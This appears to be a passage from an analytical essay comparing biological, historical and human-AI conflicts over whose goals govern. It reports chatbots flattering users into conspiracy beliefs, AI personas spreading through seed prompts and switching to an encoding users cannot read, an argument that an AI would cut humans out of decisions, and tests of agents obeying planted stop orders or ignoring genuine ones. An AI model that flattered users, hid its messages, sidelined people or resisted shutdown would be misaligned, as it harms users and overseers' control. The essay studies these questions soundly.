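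These figures are less exact than they look. Sharma and colleagues compared the software's ratings with people's and found that over 95 per cent were within one level of each other. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" from the software and a "severe" from a person count as agreement. Errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the software wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would account for about 750 of the 1,140.

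The study also measures potential for harm, which may not lead to actual harm. But the rates in the last column are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a person from one to the next.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Claude rated its own conversations. A rater with the same habits as the chatbot might overlook replies that an outside rater would find odd. But the results do not make the company look good, and the team published its rating instructions so that others could use them to rate other chatbots. Until someone does, the rates apply only to Claude's users in one week.

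### Scripts that users sent and regretted

Claude summarised groups of similar conversations so that the team could describe them without reading them. In one group, users asked for help with romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis, advice to wait three or four hours before replying, and estimates of the chance of success. Users sent the texts with little or no change and came back for the next one.

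Another summary covers about 50 cases in which users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The summaries give typical phrases, not exact quotations. Some of these users had lost a relationship or made a quarrel worse.

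Letting Claude write a message does not by itself mean losing control of it, so regret is useful evidence that a person has. Someone who says "it wasn't me" is reporting that the message went against what they wanted, which an observer would otherwise have to guess.

Even so, a user may be in conflict with a message without being in conflict with Claude. The summaries contain no sign that Claude preferred one outcome for these couples. The users asked what to say, and Claude answered. Anthropic describes the pattern as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude going along with it.

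Distorted beliefs seldom led to regret. In about 50 other cases, users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies or hidden surveillance. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still held the belief at the end of the conversation. The most common cause was flattery. A user voiced a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on that agreement.

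### What users rate highly

Users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it went on for months, so a new model alone cannot explain it. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude. Fewer users may also have complained about plain mistakes as models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. Rates rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change of topic does not explain the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

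On all three scales, conversations with at least a moderate risk received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. The proportion was well below average when users had evidently acted on a decision or value judgement they had handed over to the chatbot, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because people who don't know a belief is false have no reason to complain about it.

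A high rating therefore can't show that the user's goals govern. It also can't show that they don't, because the people who rate replies are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

The ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. A common method is to build a *preference model*, software that learns which replies people prefer and scores the chatbot's replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would reward replies that take over a user's judgement. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. It chose such replies about as often as they occurred among those generated. So this preference model neither encouraged Claude to take over, as the users' ratings might lead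 one to fear, nor discouraged it.

### Persuasion by a faster partner

Users chose what to discuss in the Claude conversations, so those conversations cannot show what a chatbot causes, whereas experiments that assign people to a chatbot at random can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

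In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public and 7.2 for the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people.

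The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned bonuses for success. They reached 8.3 points. Then 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They reached 9.7 points, still about 4 behind the AI in that experiment.

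The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, and then it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

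This is a clear case of an advantage in capability, mostly speed, producing influence. The influence also extended to behaviour. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI system to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

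Most of the effect wore off. Among participants contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. People who talk to a chatbot every day might not have time to return to their earlier opinions, but the experiments did not test that. The participants had also volunteered for a long chat with a stranger.

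Chatbots can also be less persuasive when people believe they are politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct the views of 2,144 Americans on an economic question. ChatGPT was less persuasive with participants who had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

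The debaters chose the policy positions that the AI argued for, and the researchers chose the economic ones. The same system would have argued for something else if instructed to, so the swap test points to whoever writes the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this could favour campaigns and companies that can afford the best systems. They add that even with equal access, influence could pass to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

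### Writing assistants

A writing assistant can shift people's opinions while helping them with something else, so they may not notice the influence as they would with open persuasion. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which the information scientist Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant that suggested text biased for or against social media were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

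*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an account of how this happens, based partly on logs from 1,291 sessions in which people wrote with an opinionated AI assistant. Writers spent their effort judging and extending the assistant's ideas instead of searching their memories for their own. They could reject any suggestion, but the assistant had chosen what they were reacting to. An agent who tells a principal about only some of the options has the same kind of influence.

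An AI assistant can speak for its users even if nobody has deliberately biased it. In the main experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek turned each response into a new paragraph, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, usually slightly.

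One explanation is that the drafts were good. Another is that a fluent paragraph that is nearly right seems not worth correcting. The title's claim that such help distorts how others see the writers supports the second explanation, at least for some of them. In either case, the person's own input decided which side the paragraph took. The AI controlled only emphasis and tone, but many people's opinions reach others only in such paragraphs.

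### Users who feel more in control

In ethnographic research with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, people consistently linked long use to a gain in their own agency. The gain they felt often mattered more to them than worries about the chatbot's accuracy.

A feeling of control is weak evidence of control, as users' high ratings of risky conversations with Claude suggest. Greater confidence may also do little for someone's long-term abilities or position in the world. Still, the users' account fits most of the Claude data. Roughly 93 per cent or more of the conversations scored "none" on all three scales. Someone who needs a letter to a landlord and gets a better one than they could have written has got more of what they wanted, with no hidden conflict.

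### Smartphones as parasites

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argued in a 2025 paper that smartphones can be parasites. In Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*, they define a parasite as a species that benefits from a close relationship that harms its host. They think phones began as useful partners, and that some of the most popular apps now serve app-makers and advertisers more than users. The harms they list include lost sleep, weaker friendships offline and mood disorders.

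ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), a statement from Brown's university, quotes her as saying that a phone's behaviour "frequently thwarts our expressed goals and desires" to achieve the goals of the companies behind it. Her claim is about conflicts between users and companies, so it bears directly on whose goals govern. Suppose someone picks up a phone to answer an email, watches videos for 40 minutes and never replies. The phone has then served a company that sells advertising at the expense of the person's stated goal.

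Brown and Brooks compare the remedy to the way reef fish treat cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger ones and sometimes cheat by biting them. The larger fish chases the cheat away or stops visiting it, which works because the larger fish can detect the bite and respond. Phone users often cannot tell when an app is exploiting them, since companies do not advertise how their apps hold attention. They also cannot easily respond by giving up their phones when their bank and their government expect them to have one. Brown and Brooks therefore trust collective measures, such as Australia's ban on social media for under-age users, more than individual willpower.

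The label fits loosely, because a phone has no goals apart from those its makers built in. A phone may be more like an agent who takes a commission from someone else. Brown has since put the argument more mildly. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, she praises what phones do for people with disabilities or diabetes and suggests that users ask "who is benefitting here?" It is easier to tell who benefits than who governs, but the answers can differ, as when a grocer benefits from every sale without deciding what the customer eats.

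### Personas that spread

Some chatbot users have behaved more like the hosts in biology by spreading the thing that influenced them. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes searching by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit. Their owners believed they had "awakened" their chatbot and had begun to post on behalf of its *persona*, the character it kept up in their conversations. The personas wrote about spirals, consciousness and the rights of AI systems.

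Many of these users helped spread the personas. They posted *seeds*, prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and *spores*, files for restoring a particular persona later or in another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. On some users' accounts, the persona ended up writing nearly everything. In one exchange, two personas switched to an encoding that people can't read at sight, and Lopez presumes that the users passing the messages along no longer understood them.

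Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms the user, and judges that most of the personas do, mainly by feeding false beliefs. The cases varied widely. Some seemed harmless or even good for the user, and most did not involve full psychosis.

This evidence is limited because Lopez could find only people who posted in public, and people who post manifestos are not typical users. Nobody counted those who met a similar persona and lost interest, or who talked to one privately for years without harm. Even 2,000 accounts like those Lopez found would be only about one for every 95,000 of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users that Lopez assumes.

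A reader raised a deeper objection in the comments, that people who believe a chatbot is a suffering, humanlike being have an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. Their kindness may be misguided, but that does not mean they have been infected. The reader compared the infection account to describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that makes its hosts build large halls and read it aloud to each other, which leaves out that Christians spread the text because they believe it.

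Lopez answered that consent doesn't settle the question, since an ant with the fungus might feel happy too. This is right about harm, but the reader's point still matters for whose goals govern. Unlike an infected ant, a person acting on a belief can change course when the belief changes, and Lopez reports that users often recovered after catching their persona in a lie too blatant to ignore. But Lopez also thinks the personas planted some of the beliefs, especially the users' sense of their own importance. If so, the users were pursuing goals that the chatbot had helped to give them.

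The timing offers a crude swap test, because the chatbot changed while the users stayed much the same. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge in early April, soon after OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in late March. Cases declined in August, after OpenAI retired the model. This suggests that the users alone don't explain the cases and that the model contributed to them. But OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats in April, and seeds were spreading at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed.

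### What parasite biology would predict

*Persona Parasitology*, a later post on the same forum, takes the comparison literally enough to test it. It argues that what copies itself is a pattern of information, which can exist in models, people and online text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the pattern that produced it spreads at the user's expense, so the persona's friendliness is no evidence of safety.

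In biology, how much a parasite harms its host depends partly on how it spreads. A persona that relies on one user coming back for months needs that user to stay well. One that spreads through posts needs a user only until they have posted, and one that spreads by getting its text into the training data of future models needs nothing from the user after the upload. The post therefore predicts that personas in long private relationships will be less harmful than those that push people to publish.

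It also predicts that distinct strains of the personas will appear, that traits helping them spread will persist while spiral imagery fades, and that evasive versions will emerge within months if companies try to suppress them. It would count personas that still look uniform in late 2026 as evidence against strong selection.

A year may be too short for that. If a variant takes two weeks to pass from one user to the next and spreads 10 per cent better than its rivals, its ratio to them grows about twelvefold in a year, since 1.1<sup>26</sup> is about 12. A variant that began as one in a thousand would still be about one in 85. The post acknowledges that slow spread would delay the signs. It also lists differences from biology that could make its forecasts wrong, including that patterns of text can mix freely, models can reason about what works, and companies replace their models every few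 months.

### The user now and the user later

The case that a chatbot has its own goals is weakest in the most common situation, when it agrees with the user. If Claude agrees with a user who suspects a partner of cheating, it would probably also agree with a user who suspected the opposite. The user supplies the content, so by the swap test the user's wishes at that moment direct the conversation.

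Lopez's personas are harder to explain this way, because people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes. That convergence is the best evidence that some of the direction came from the model, but it may reflect shared training data and copied seeds more than any goal the model had.

Developers have a stronger claim to govern. They decide how to train a model, what it may argue and when to withdraw it, so they can correct millions of user-chatbot pairs at once, though this power is not absolute. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company brought it back within days. Lopez credits the model with inspiring the protest, but the pressure on OpenAI came from its customers.

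Much of the remaining conflict is between what a user wants now and what the same user will want later. The weighted sum can describe this too, with both sets of wishes belonging to one person:

V(*x*) = *w*·U<sub>now</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *w*)·U<sub>later</sub>(*x*)

Suppose a user asks whether they were right to cut off their sister. A flattering reply scores 0.9 now and 0.3 later, and a reply that questions the decision scores 0.5 now and 0.8 later. If the immediate score has weight *w* and the later score has weight 1 − *w*, the chatbot flatters when 0.4*w* > 0.5(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above about 0.56. Training only on instant ratings would make *w* equal to 1. The developer sets *w* by deciding when and how to collect ratings, even if it has no view on the user's decision.

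Sharma and colleagues recommend training on longer-term outcomes, which would lower *w*. They do not want the chatbot to decide what is good for users, because they hold that people have to discover their own values and that a chatbot that substituted its judgement, however kindly, would disempower them in another way. The alternative is to ask users to rate the conversation again later. That should help with messages people regret sending, since approval of those conversations had already dropped. It would help much less with false beliefs, because users who had acted on them still gave a thumbs up.

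## What decided control across the cases

In nearly all of the eight cases, each side got its way on something. The table gives the usual result when the components' goals conflicted and what, if anything, changed that result.

| Case | More capable part, and at what | Whose goals prevailed in conflicts | By what means | What reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brain | Cortex, at planning and learning | Mostly the drives' | Reward signals that train the cortex | Stronger motives; drugs that quiet hunger neurons |
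| Parasites | Host, at nearly everything except steering itself | The parasite's, on a few behaviours | Venom, or cells and chemicals in the right place | An older rival parasite; killing the parasite (partly) |
| Mitochondria and other microbes in cells | Mitochondria at releasing energy, the nucleus at nearly everything else | Mostly the nucleus's; sometimes *Wolbachia*'s | Control of the genes for most proteins | Sterility genes, until restorer genes evolved |
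| Selfish genes and cancer | The rest of the genome or body, at building defences | Usually the majority's | Many possible suppressors; immune cells | New elements without a matching defence; fast-changing tumours |
| Regents and ministers | Minister, at governing | Often the minister's | Appointments, soldiers, bringing up the ruler | The minister's death, if the ruler could command guards |
| Hired agents | Agent, at judging the options | The principal's in the main, the agent's at the margin | Hidden effort; choosing what to report | Second opinions; evidence the principal could check |
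| AI-assisted brain interfaces | Software, at steering | The user's, among goals the designers listed | The user's signal, blended with the machine's | Misread signals; a second attempt often repaired the error |
| Chatbots | Chatbot, at producing text and arguments quickly | Usually the user's wishes at that moment | Agreement, ready-made wording, many claims | Regret; time; the developer withdrawing the model |

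The word "prevailed" covers anything from a slight tilt to complete control. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, a review of how such conflicts evolve, suggest measuring the difference. They start from an outcome *z* that two parties can both affect, where one party does best at *z*<sub>1</sub> and the other at *z*<sub>2</sub>. As long as *z* lies between the two, the first party's power is

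1 − |*z* − *z*<sub>1</sub>| / |*z*<sub>2</sub> − *z*<sub>1</sub>|.

In one example, a female fruit fly does best if she mates again after 2 days, and her first mate does best if she waits 18 days, the rest of her life. She waits 4 days, so her power is 7/8 and his is 1/8.

They also propose measuring power by how far each party falls short of its best possible number of offspring. If waiting 4 days leaves each fly 5 per cent short, their power is equal on this measure. A party may end up much closer to the other's preferred outcome than to its own and still lose little that matters to it.

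### Greater capability

The more capable component did not always govern. The second and third columns match for many regents, but they differ for the ant and its fungus and for the cortex and the drives. Louis XIV knew much less about finance than Fouquet did, but he had the power to imprison him.

Capability still mattered. Estate agents got more for their own houses than for their clients', and an AI system moved people's political opinions further than champion debaters did. Knowledge gave an advantage mainly where the other side had no independent way to check. Volunteers in a short chat couldn't look up dozens of claims, but home sellers could look up nearby prices, and the hypothalamus receives its own signals about the body's energy stores. The Frankish mayors fit this pattern less well, because they controlled the kings more through land and soldiers than through information.

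Someone could defend the premise by saying that the fungus is the more capable party at steering a dying ant, but that would again make the premise true by definition.

Queller and Strassmann list ten sources of power in biological conflicts: proximity, timing, size and strength, weapons, barriers, information, flexibility, complexity, numbers, and the choice of partners. Intelligence helps most with information and flexibility. A simple organism can have several of the others. The fungus, for example, has proximity because it is inside the ant.

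### Ownership of the signals that shape wants

In several cases, one side influenced the other's goals. The drives shape which goals the cortex learns. The Fujiwara brought up the emperors they served, and Go-Sanjō, the emperor who opened an office to inspect title deeds, had not needed their goodwill. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings choose which signals count. With deep brain stimulation, a patient's wish to keep the device on may come partly from the device.

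This explanation applies only when the other component can learn or be persuaded. An estate agent can advise a seller to accept a low price without changing her wish for a high one. The *t* haplotype disables rival sperm, which have no wants to shape. Childeric may have wanted to keep his throne as much as any king did, but Pippin had the army and deposed him.

Contraception shows a further limit, since the genes built the reward for sex and still lost control of what people did with it.

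The table probably understates how often shaping wants decides the outcome, because its third column counts only conflicts.

### The power of correction

More cases fit this explanation than the previous one. The nucleus can disable a mitochondrial gene that causes sterility, and OpenAI could withdraw a model from millions of users. Xuan could replace the guards' commanders, while Childeric commanded no guards.

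Some species correct their partners by choosing among them. In partner choice, one species directs help to the more cooperative members of the other. Foster and Kokko write that both theory and data suggest this is central to cooperation in many mutualisms (relationships that benefit both species). The bobtail squid seems to treat the luminous bacteria it houses more harshly. According to Queller and Strassmann, it produces antimicrobial compounds when the bacteria's light-making enzyme isn't working.

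The squid responds to a failure its body can detect, but several people in the other cases could not detect the failures that affected them. A home seller can dismiss her agent and a chatbot user can close the window, but neither will do so over a loss they haven't noticed. Users who regretted a message could have closed the window at any time, but they had no reason to until the message was sent.

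The brain is a different kind of exception. The cortex has some ways to correct the drives, such as appetite drugs, but it usually has no motive to use them, because most of its motives come from the drives.

Concluding from the outcome that the winner had the power to correct the loser also risks circular reasoning. Xuan's case avoids this because he made his new appointments before the family fell, so an observer at court could have seen the power shift before anyone used it. The evidence for Childeric's weakness is mostly his defeat, together with his charter to Carloman.

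Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Symbiosis in the Game of Life*, tested a related idea in a simulation based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Patterns could merge into composites, which then competed. The fitter composites had significantly more management, Turney's term for one partner's ability to control the relationship. This supports the view that correction makes a union more successful, but it doesn't show which partner will do the correcting.

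### Shared fate

If two components can only survive and reproduce together, their goals should conflict less often. The Fujiwara and the mayors fit this, since the Fujiwara married into the ruling line and did not replace it, while the mayors had not married into it and did. A worm that needs its host to be eaten has no long-term use for a healthy host, whereas *Wolbachia* needs its host's daughters to breed. An estate agent who sells his own house shares the owner's fate because he is the owner.

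Shared fate restrains a component only if selection or foresight acts on the shared result. Cancer is the clearest example of this restraint failing. Nearly every tumour dies with its patient, but it grows anyway because no cell can foresee what will happen to the body in a year.

Even where shared fate reduces conflict, it doesn't determine who wins the conflicts that remain. Queller and Strassmann distinguish reducing a conflict of interest, for example through shared reproduction, from suppressing the conflict that is left, and they point out that some usually is. Mitochondria share nearly all their interests with the nucleus, yet they still gain when their host has extra daughters.

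### Having more to lose

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs asked what gives one side the advantage when two lineages evolve against each other. One answer was the *life-dinner principle*, that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. A rabbit that loses a race to a fox dies, but a fox that loses only misses a meal, so slow running should disappear from rabbits faster than from foxes.

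Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* applies this to parasites. A parasite that loses to its host usually dies, while a host that loses usually just has fewer offspring. The ant and the cockroach are exceptions, since both die. But selection for resistance is weak if few hosts meet the parasite, as with the copepods. If one host in a hundred meets it and leaves no offspring, a gene that protected its carriers completely would raise their average number of offspring by about 1 per cent. The gene would not spread if the protection itself reduced their offspring by more than that.

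Queller and Strassmann think this second effect, the rarity of the enemy, is probably the sounder principle. They object to the first because a fox that loses every race starves, so over all its races it may have as much at stake as the rabbit.

The principle also predicts only which lineage will adapt faster. In the copepod experiments, the young larva had more at stake than the older one but still lost. Among people, stakes affect control by motivating effort, as in Stigler's account of the oil quotas, but people also need the means to act. A king about to lose his throne had at least as much at stake as the mayor who wanted it, but he had no army.

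### Speed, and the Red King effect

Speed was an advantage in several cases. Tumour cells evolve faster than their patient can, and people invented contraceptives much faster than genes could respond. The AI system's lead over coached debaters also depended on speed, but in acting rather than adapting.

In *The Red King Effect* (2003), Bergstrom and Lachmann used game theory to study how two species that help each other come to divide the benefits. They found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share.

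Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) restate the model with simple numbers in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*. Each individual deals with one member of the other species and is either generous or selfish. If at least one partner is generous, both receive a benefit of 2. A lone generous partner gives up 1, while two generous partners give up 0.5 each. So each ends up with 1.5 if both are generous. If only one is, the generous partner ends up with 1 and the selfish partner with 2. If neither is, both get nothing.

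Let *y* be the fraction of the other species that is generous. A generous individual gets 1.5*y* + 1·(1 − *y*) = 1 + 0.5*y* on average, and a selfish one gets 2*y*, so selfish individuals do better when *y* is above 2/3. Within each species, the type that does better becomes more common.

Suppose that half of each species is generous at the start, and that one species evolves eight times as fast as the other. Generous members do better in both species at first, so generosity spreads in both. By the time two-thirds of the fast species is generous, only about 51 per cent of the slow one is. From then on, selfish members do better in the slow species, while generous members still do better in the fast one. Eventually the whole slow species is selfish, with each member getting 2, and the whole fast species is generous, with each member getting 1.

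The fast species wins if both species start more than two-thirds generous, because selfishness then does better in both and the fast species becomes selfish first. But if all starting mixtures are equally likely and the difference in speed is extreme, the slow species wins whenever its own generous share starts below two-thirds, so it wins from two-thirds of the starting points. At equal speeds it would win from half.

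In a related book chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain the advantage as a form of commitment. Slow evolution "ties the hands of a species", so its partner has to adapt to it. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal is similarly constrained and benefits because her subordinates can count on her not to interfere.

### When the slow partner loses its advantage

Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found a harsher version of the effect in microbes that live inside a slowly evolving host. Suppose each unit of help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4, neither side can give more than one unit, and the host helps each microbe in proportion to the help it gets from it. A microbe then does best by helping fully whenever the host returns more than a quarter of a unit for full help. Hosts therefore evolve to return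 barely more than that, which leaves the host with about 3.75 and the microbe with almost nothing, although each would get 3 if both helped fully. In simulations, the microbes' average payoff settled at less than a tenth of the hosts'.

This depends on the host's ability to respond to each microbe separately. When simulated hosts responded only to the average, cooperation soon collapsed. The microbes also could not leave. Frean and Abraham compare them to workers who put up with poor conditions because moving to another employer is risky, and expect less extreme results where leaving is possible.

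The original effect can also reverse. Gokhale and Traulsen increased the number of players in the game from two to twenty, while still requiring only one generous player to produce the benefit. A large group usually includes someone generous, so selfishness becomes the better strategy once about 6 per cent of the other species is generous. The faster-evolving species then gains the advantage from nearly all starting points. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that adding rewards to the model, or making the payoffs or the numbers of partners unequal, can also move the advantage from one species to the other.

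Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) raise a more basic difficulty in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*. They vary the payoff *k* that each partner gets when both are generous, which was 1.5 in the worked example. The threshold for selfishness is 1/(3 − *k*), so at *k* = 0.5 the threshold falls to 0.4, and the faster species does better. They also model finite populations, in which chance mutations occasionally move a pair from one arrangement to the other. Over a long enough time both results reverse, so the slower species does better at *k* = 0.5 but worse at 1.5.

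In that long run, the strength of selection and population size mattered most. Generation time and mutation rate, which most people would think of as speed, had almost no effect unless mutations were frequent. When an interaction matters less to one partner, selection on that partner is weaker, and in the mutualisms with *k* = 0.5 this eventually helped it. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, the life-dinner principle held, and the side that was faster by any measure usually did better and never did worse. Large populations under strong selection may take too long to reach the long run for it to matter.

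There is little field evidence. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* applies the idea of extended phenotypes to corals and the algae inside their cells. But it says the model may need to change for a partnership between one coral and many algae, and that testing such models will require data on the genetic diversity of both partners.

So the table supports speed as an explanation for several open conflicts, but slowness as an explanation for at most some partnerships. The brain loosely resembles Frean and Abraham's host and microbe, since the hypothalamus's rules change over many generations while the cortex relearns within a lifetime to fit whatever those rules reward, but the cortex has no separate offspring to give up.

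### Evolved goals and conscious plans

The first four rows describe as-if goals that selection produced, whereas the regents and hired agents had plans of their own. This difference affects how far the general theory carries over. A slowly evolving species can gain an advantage without intending to, because it changes little while its partner adapts. A person can gain the same advantage by refusing to change an offer, but the other party knows that the person could soon give in.

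Selection also needs many attempts, and Pippin had never deposed a king before. Instead he could plan ahead, putting his men in office and getting a pope to anoint him, and he could have changed the plan if the pope had refused.

Past experience of a kind of conflict can matter even against a new opponent. Queller and Strassmann give the example of the brown tree snake, which had long hunted birds elsewhere and wiped out birds on Guam that had no recent history with snakes. A new cancer is in the same position as those birds because it has to evolve from scratch in each patient. A child king also had no experience, while the family he faced might have held the mayor's office for generations.

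The type of evidence also varies, since biologists can run experiments and historians cannot. The eight cases were selected from well-known ones, so the number that fit an explanation is little evidence of how often it holds elsewhere. The last two rows have the shortest record, and the software in the interface studies had no goal of its own that could conflict with the user's.

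## How far the cases apply to a human joined to a more capable AI

Most of the eight cases involve two parties whose goals can conflict. Joining a person to an AI system would add a third party, the company that trained the AI and would probably keep updating it. That company would hold several of the sources of control that decided whose goals governed in the other cases.

### Who would hold what

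The drives control the training signal in the brain, but in a human-AI pair the company would control it by default, even if the person's reactions contributed to it.

Either the person or the company could end the arrangement. A person who ends it may lose a job that depends on it. The company could withdraw the AI from every customer, or change it in ways too small for a customer to notice.

The AI would choose, from moment to moment, which options the person saw. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how supervision can become a rubber stamp when a machine has already framed the question, listed the alternatives and picked a default. It also describes how users gradually absorb the values in advice they mistake for neutral information, so that a few developers end up influencing the values of whole populations. It acknowledges that AI advice can also show people alternatives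 they would never have considered.

The AI would also act faster than the person. The person could make it wait, but would then lose some of the advantage that made joining worthwhile.

The company's interests may differ from the pair's. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a firm that builds a machine that people can delegate decisions to. In some settings, the machine people would use most makes the human-machine team perform worse than another machine would, and a firm that wants the most use will build it anyway. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them.

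### An uneven gap

The argument from asymmetry rests on the assumption that the AI part will be far more capable than the human part. That is already true of some abilities. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on one famous mathematics problem in September 2026. In the persuasion experiments, the AI outperformed coached debaters because it wrote faster and at greater length.

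Current systems also make mistakes that few human assistants would. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) hid fake orders to stop work in files that AI agents read during a task, and gave the agents no way to check who had sent the orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake orders, and Fable 5 obeyed one.

The gap is clearest in speed and in the number of copies. A faster connection to one brain would narrow the speed gap a little but would not change the number of copies.

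### A partner that slows things down

Someone who expects the AI to govern can accept that capability alone doesn't determine whose goals prevail. On this view, the AI will plan better than the person, and waiting for the person's approval will slow its plans. An AI that pursues almost any goal will therefore tend to make decisions before the person hears of them, and will consult the person only when a plan needs something the AI can't supply, such as a legal signature. The AI doesn't have to dislike the person or want power for its own sake to act this way. By niplav's incentive argument, an AI with different goals from the human's would remove the human from the pair.

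Chess is a small precedent. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* says that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, teams of human grandmasters and computers outplayed computers alone. After that, a human partner made the computer worse. Ray Kurzweil, who has now joined Subsense, once expected a similarly temporary benefit from merging. According to a comment under niplav's post, he supported connecting brains to computers but thought this would keep people level with AI for only a couple more decades.

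In Mohseni's model, such an AI could be restrained by its need for human help. Humans and an AI divide a stock of resources, and *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without that help. An AI that cares nothing for people will give them at most 1 − *θ* of the resources, because their help is worth no more than that to it. Suppose that AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands. Under the formula for human welfare that Mohseni's calculations use, people then need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal that gives them more than a quarter and that the AI would accept is possible only if *θ* is below 0.75, assuming that the human work the AI relies on takes no more than a quarter to sustain. Even then, an AI that bargains hard could leave them with less than a quarter.

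This condition does not include the AI's capability, so even a much more capable AI would have a reason to pay people if it still needed them. This is further evidence against the second premise as people usually state it. However, Mohseni assumes that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable. If so, the premise may become true for a different reason.

The model describes whole populations, but for a single pair it suggests asking what the AI needs from this particular person. Mohseni finds that when the AI can get the same help from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal. A person who contributes only a signature is in that position, because millions of other people can sign.

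### An AI with no rival aims

All of this supposes that the AI has an aim the person gets in the way of. Those who expect the human to govern reply that developers can train an AI to have no such aim, and instead to try to do what the person wants and accept correction when it has misunderstood. Mohseni quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine that pursues human preferences but is uncertain about them "will defer to human control actions". Such a machine has reason to ask the person, since the answer tells it what to aim for. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* adds that developers can craft the data an AI learns from and monitor its actions and thinking, though it concedes that this may be hard with superhuman AI.

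Some recent evidence supports this position. Biyani and colleagues inserted requests to stop into recorded tasks, let the AI agents check that the requests were genuine, and ran 63,000 tests on seven current models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a second set and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions of real developers' work. Four of the seven complied every time in the developers' sessions. At a failure rate of 1.4 per cent, an AI that a person told to stop ten times a day would continue about once a week.

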